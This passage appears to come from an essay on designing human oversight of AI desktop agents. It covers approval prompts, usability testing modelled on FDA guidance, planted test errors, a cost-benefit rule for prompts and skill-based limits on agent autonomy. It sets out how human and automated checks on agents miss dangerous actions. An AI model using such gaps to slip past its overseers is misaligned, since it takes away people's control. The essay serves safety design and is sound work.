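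People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who considered changes accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from people given no exercise. The abstract's conclusion that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than this comparison supports. An adjusted analysis in the paper reports lower odds of accurate feedback for people who did that exercise than for those who did none. The same analysis reverses the raw finding that people were less accurate on flawed drafts, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong. Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, though doing both did not reliably reduce overreliance.

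An operator who had to answer a question before each of fifty prompts would probably start answering automatically or turn the prompts off. Forcing operators to answer first is better suited to a few important decisions. For example, when the agent is about to permanently delete anything, the system could require the shop owner to type how many receipts should be left before it shows the agent's figure.

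### Testing with the people who will use the control

The best available model for testing a control is FDA's guidance on whether people can use a medical device safely, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). FDA reissued it in August, and Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, reports that the central framework is unchanged.

In the 2016 edition of its guidance, the FDA asks medical device makers to identify the critical tasks, in which a user's mistake could cause serious harm, and then have representative users perform all of them with the final design. A maker needs at least 15 participants from each distinct group, such as nurses and patients at home. Its own employees normally can't take part. Participants must not think aloud, because people don't do that in real use. They should receive only the training that actual users would get,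 and then wait at least an hour or so before the test, since people forget. If participants make serious mistakes and the maker responds with better instructions or more training, it has to supply new data showing that the change works.

For a desktop agent, the groups might be shop owners and programmers. The critical tasks would include refusing a dangerous request, stopping a run and restoring a deleted file. The test should also cover rare but dangerous situations, as the FDA recommends for medical devices. Shop owners who would normally install the agent without reading the manual should skip it in the test too.

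Fifteen test participants are enough to reveal common design faults. If a confusing button causes 10 percent of users to make a mistake, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one of 15 participants will make it. But if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18 percent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval). To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 percent of users fail, a maker would need to test about 300 people and see no failures.

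Agents also change much more often than infusion pumps, so repeating the full test for every update would be impractical. The FDA's approach to modified devices offers a partial solution. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026), a maker whose modification doesn't affect any critical task can explain why it doesn't, instead of submitting a full validation test. An agent maker could likewise skip the test after changing a colour scheme, but repeat it after rewriting the permission prompt.

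Even a well-run validation test takes place while the control is new to its users, so it can show that shop owners understand a prompt but not whether they will still read it three weeks later.

### Planting errors, as airports do

Airport security officers can screen thousands of bags without encountering a bomb, so an airport can't judge their attention by how many bombs they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a weapon or other prohibited item to the image of a real passenger's bag. A message then tells the officer that the item was a test and whether they caught it. At many airports, EU rules require officers who miss too many of these test items to retrain and pass an image test before they screen bags again.

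An agent's software could plant dangerous requests among real ones, much as Anthropic did in its experiment by changing the text of a single prompt. A shop owner might see a request to send the customer list to an unknown address. If the owner approved it, the software would not send the list and would explain what the owner had missed. To test final review, the software could put a wrong total in a report and correct it before anyone relied on it.

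Planting errors makes errors more common, which may keep operators alert. The hit rate is still a fair measure as long as the planting continues and operators can't tell planted errors from real ones, because they then have to treat both alike. If the deployer stops planting errors, attention may drop and the old hit rate may no longer apply.

Operators can learn to recognise signs of a test instead of the threat itself. In X-ray images, the inserted object sometimes fits the bag badly, although one study found such flaws in only about one image in six, with a small effect on detection. A planted permission request would stand out if it were unrelated to the agent's current task. The deployer also has to count refusals of safe requests. Companies can cheat by planting errors that anyone would catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people's success ranged from one in 12 to nine in 12 depending on the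 defect. An outside body should therefore choose the errors, preferably from real incidents.

Measuring an individual operator's detection rate takes a lot of data. An operator who catches 80 percent of threats on average could easily score from about 60 to 95 percent on 20 planted ones, even if all were equally difficult. With 200, the range would narrow to about 74 to 86 percent. A company that disciplined operators over a month's results might mostly be responding to chance.

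Planted errors are also a form of surveillance. A manager looking for someone to blame after an accident could use a record of everything an employee missed. The company needs only the combined hit rate of everyone who sees a prompt to judge whether it works. Individual scores are easier to justify when they determine who may approve dangerous actions. Operators should know beforehand that the company plants errors and what it does with the results. If an operator uses a private computer, the scores could stay on that machine.

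Testing the real operators during their own work partly avoids the problem of unrepresentative testers, because it shows how they behave when their own files are at stake. But if the tests are voluntary, careful people might be more likely to agree to them.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

Once a deployer has measured how often operators catch dangerous actions, it can estimate whether a prompt is worth the interruption. Let p be the chance that an action is dangerous, d the share of dangerous actions that operators detect and stop, H the harm from one dangerous action, and c the cost of asking about one action. The deployer should keep the prompt if:

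p × d × H > c

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous action does $10,000 of damage, and each prompt takes a minute of an operator's time, which costs 50 cents at $30 an hour. If operators stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, each prompt would prevent $1.36 of harm on average and be worth keeping. If they stopped 5 percent, roughly the rate for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts, each prompt would prevent 50 cents of harm and only break even.

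Approval prompts prevent less harm if another safeguard acts first. Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 5.2 percent of the rest. If operators also had to approve every action the reviewer allowed, each prompt would prevent about 6 cents of harm (0.001 × 0.11 × 0.052 × $10,000). Each prompt costs 50 cents, so the prompts would be worth keeping only for actions that are much riskier than average.

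The rule can also compare two versions of a prompt. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people stopped 45 percent of dangerous requests with the short description and 76 percent with the fullest one, but the median decision took 17 seconds longer. At $30 an hour, that time costs 14 cents, while the extra detection would be worth about $3.08 with the same p and H. People also refused more safe requests with the fullest description, 14 percent instead of 8, but each needless refusal would have to cost about $50 to cancel the benefit. Half of the requests in the experiment were dangerous, so detection would probably be lower at work.

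Both c and d depend on the other prompts an operator sees. An extra prompt that seems worthwhile by itself may make operators less attentive to the others, so the deployer should compare whole sets of prompts. The deployer also has to estimate p and H, which are usually much harder to know than the cost of a minute.

A prompt can pass this test and still leave most of the expected harm in place. At a detection rate of 13.6 percent, $8.64 of the original $10 per action remains. If the harm were $10 million instead of $10,000, even a prompt that stopped one dangerous action in 1,000 would pass easily, but no sensible company would rely on it. Expected cost is also the same for a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000, although the shop would survive only the smaller loss. For catastrophic harm, the deployer should first ask whether the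 agent needs to be able to take the action at all.

The rule also leaves out accountability. A company may want a named person to approve every dismissal letter, even if that person seldom finds a mistake, because the employee is entitled to an answer from somebody. This justifies a human decision only if the person has the time and authority to make one. The rule also ignores who bears each cost, since the company saves the 50 cents while a customer may suffer the $10,000 loss.

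### Tying autonomy to demonstrated skill

If operators differ in what they can oversee, what an agent is allowed to do could depend on the skills its operator has demonstrated. A new user's agent might at first make only reversible changes in one folder. Before it could delete files permanently, the user would have to tell dangerous deletions from harmless ones, stop a practice run and restore a file. Companies could do the same with staff, and later plant errors to check whether they still have the skills.

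One objection is that requiring a test would exclude ordinary users. The shop owner can't afford an IT department and may gain more from an agent than a programmer would. A test could also exclude people with disabilities or limited English who know their business well. Some people who failed would switch to an agent with no limits. Passing would not guarantee safety, since experienced users often turn the prompts off.

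These are strong arguments against a general licence to use agents, but weaker ones against limits on particular actions. For example, the shop owner's agent could send email with the owner's approval, but run its scripts in a sandbox because the owner can't read them. When many users fail a test, the maker should first suspect the control. If a device doesn't accommodate users with functional limitations, the FDA expects its maker to state clearly what abilities safe use requires. Agent makers could at least do the same, for example by warning that a setting is safe only for people who can read shell commands.

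It also matters who would bear the damage. Adults may reasonably risk their own receipts once they understand that a deletion is permanent. They have a weaker claim to let an agent act on customers' medical records or employees' pay, so requiring them to pass a skills test or get a qualified person's approval is easier to defend. Nobody has yet shown that passing such a test predicts how well a person oversees an agent months later, so a maker that introduced one should start with the few actions that could do serious and irreversible harm to other people.
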